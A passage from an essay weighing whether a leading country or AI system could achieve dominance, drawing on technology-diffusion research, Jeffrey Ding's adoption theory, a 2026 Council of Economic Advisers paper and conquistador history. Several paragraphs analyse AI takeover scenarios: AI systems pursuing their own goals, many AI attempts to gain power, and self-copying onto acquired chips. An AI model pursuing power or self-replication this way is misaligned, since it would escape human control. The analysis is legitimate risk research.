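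Averages of this kind are a poor guide to how quickly a leader's closest rivals catch up, because they include countries that had no money to buy a new machine or no electricity to run it. The Soviet Union copied the atomic bomb in four years because it tried much harder than countries usually do to adopt a new technology. A leader that wants to dominate has to stay ahead of the fastest follower, so even an average delay of 45 years would not protect it.

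A technology can also reach a country without being widely used there. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates arrival from extent of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. A technology's use over time follows a similar curve in each country, shifted to the right where it arrived late and down where it is used less. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018), a blog post about this research, gives an average delay of 130 years for the spindles used in cotton mills. Delays in poor and rich countries have since become more alike, but the gap in intensity of use has widened. Delays explain much of why incomes diverged in the nineteenth century, and differences in use explain the divergence in the twentieth.

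This weakens the argument that copying will keep AI competition balanced, because a follower might obtain an AI model within months but lack the chips to run many copies of it, or the companies to use them.

In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrank by about 4 per cent a year, a rate that halves a gap in about 17 years. The gaps closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. But countries that were ahead in one technology were usually ahead in others. A leader can therefore stay ahead even if it loses its advantage in each technology, as long as it adopts the next one early.

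### Invention and adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that economic leadership depends less on where people invent a technology than on how widely an economy uses it. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry. According to Meacci's (2025) review, Ding examines three industrial revolutions and finds that Britain, Germany and the United States became leaders in productivity by spreading technology through many industries.

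In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, another review of Ding's book, Wellisz (2024) recalls that American officials in the 1980s feared Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the world's leading economy. It did not, and Japan's share of world output was slightly lower in 2001 than in 1973. Ding argues that leading a few new industries mattered less than using computers throughout the economy, which the United States did better.

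In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, Ding stressed that he was asking only how technology could have made Britain the economic leader, if technology drove its rise. He was not offering a full explanation of why Britain became a great power. Even this narrower claim is hard to test with three industrial revolutions. Countries that are growing for other reasons can also afford more machines, so wide adoption may partly result from success.

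If Ding is right, a country with a slightly weaker AI model but more engineers, better electricity supplies and companies more willing to use AI could gain more from it than the country with the best model. Wide adoption would help an AI system pursue its own goals only if its copies could use the machines they ran for those goals. Past technologies spread slowly because people had to learn new skills and rebuild factories around them. An AI system that could do this work itself might spread much faster, though it would still need permission to enter the factories.

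### A second Great Divergence

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a White House paper published in January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. The "Great Divergence" is historians' term for the period when industrialising countries began to grow much faster than the rest. The Council considers whether AI could cause a second divergence, and presents the Trump administration's policies as groundwork for American dominance in AI.

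The United States appears to have a large lead in AI. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. In May 2025 the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing power, a much larger share than Britain ever had of world manufacturing. However, the computing figure comes from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI chip clusters. The investment figures also leave out Chinese government spending, which the Council of Economic Advisers estimates at $56 billion for 2025.

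The lead looks much smaller in other figures from the same paper. Seven countries had models among the top 200, and Israel, the furthest behind, trailed the United States by only 11 months. The United States accounted for 19 per cent of visits to ChatGPT, and middle-income countries for half of all AI use in 2024. On Ding's theory, these figures on use matter more than those on investment.

The first Great Divergence, during the Industrial Revolution, put a group of countries ahead of the rest of the world. Between 1750 and 1900, Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from 23 to 62 per cent, but no European country ever had most of the world's industry, and the United States passed them all. If AI followed this pattern, several countries would become much richer than the others and continue to compete among themselves, instead of the United States becoming dominant.

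The administration's plan to gain dominance by exporting technology may also backfire. After Britain lifted its restrictions on exporting machinery, foreign manufacturers could buy the machines they needed to compete with it. Selling access to an AI model over the internet transfers less technology than selling a machine, but the European Union has agreed to buy $40 billion worth of American AI chips, which it could use to run anyone's models.

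An 11-month delay in AI could leave a follower further behind than a 45-year delay would have with earlier technologies, because AI is improving much faster. If another country had followed Britain's path 45 years later, growing by 0.48 per cent a year, Britain would have been about 24 per cent richer. If AI doubles in ability every year, a leader will be almost twice as capable as a follower 11 months behind.

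The Council of Economic Advisers mostly leaves aside AI that could do everything people can do. Its collected estimates of AI's effect on the size of the economy range from about 1 to 45 per cent, and nearly all of them assume that AI will replace only part of human work. Its comparison therefore helps little in judging whether one AI system could dominate the others.

### Selected successes

People remember the conquerors who succeeded, which makes conquest look easier than it was. Kokotajlo denies that he has chosen unusual cases, pointing out that three men from the same small region beat three different powers within a few decades, and that the conquistadors did not have a long list of failures. But some did fail. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, who defeated him. Narváez later landed in Florida with several hundred men, and only four of those who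 marched inland survived. The Mapuche people of southern Chile held off the Spanish and their successors until the nineteenth century.

Suppose 100 small expeditions set out, and each has a 3 per cent chance of conquering an empire. About three will succeed, and someone who has read only about those three will badly overestimate the next one's chances. But if the attempts are independent, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Similarly, if many AI systems try to gain power, one could become dominant even if each attempt is likely to fail. Early failures would warn people, though, which would make later attempts harder.

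No state or company has ever achieved the strongest form of dominance, which is control over every rival on Earth. For most of history nobody could have, because armies and orders travelled too slowly to reach the whole world. The lack of a past example is therefore weaker evidence against future dominance than it would be if many leaders had had the means and failed.

### What past leaders lacked

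Human rulers die, and their followers may not stay loyal. Alexander the Great conquered an empire from Greece to India, but he died at 32 and his generals fought over it. Pizarro's fellow Spaniards murdered him in 1541, nine years after he entered the Inca empire. An AI system does not grow old, and its copies might have fewer reasons to betray it, though they could still diverge. But developers replace today's AI systems every few months, so these systems have a succession problem too.

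No past leader could copy its workforce. Cortés started with about 500 soldiers and could not turn them into 5,000, so he had to find allies. Britain's population took most of a century to double, and a skilled mechanic needed years of training. An AI system that obtained ten times as many chips could have ten times as many equally skilled workers almost immediately, so it would depend much less on recruiting others. This is the best reason to think that a leading AI system could do more than past cases suggest.

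But copying software does not copy the chips and electricity it runs on, so an AI system would still depend on suppliers for both. An AI system with a perfect plan for a new weapon would also need factories to make it, as the United States did in 1947. Rival AI systems could copy themselves too, so the advantage would go to whichever could get more chips.
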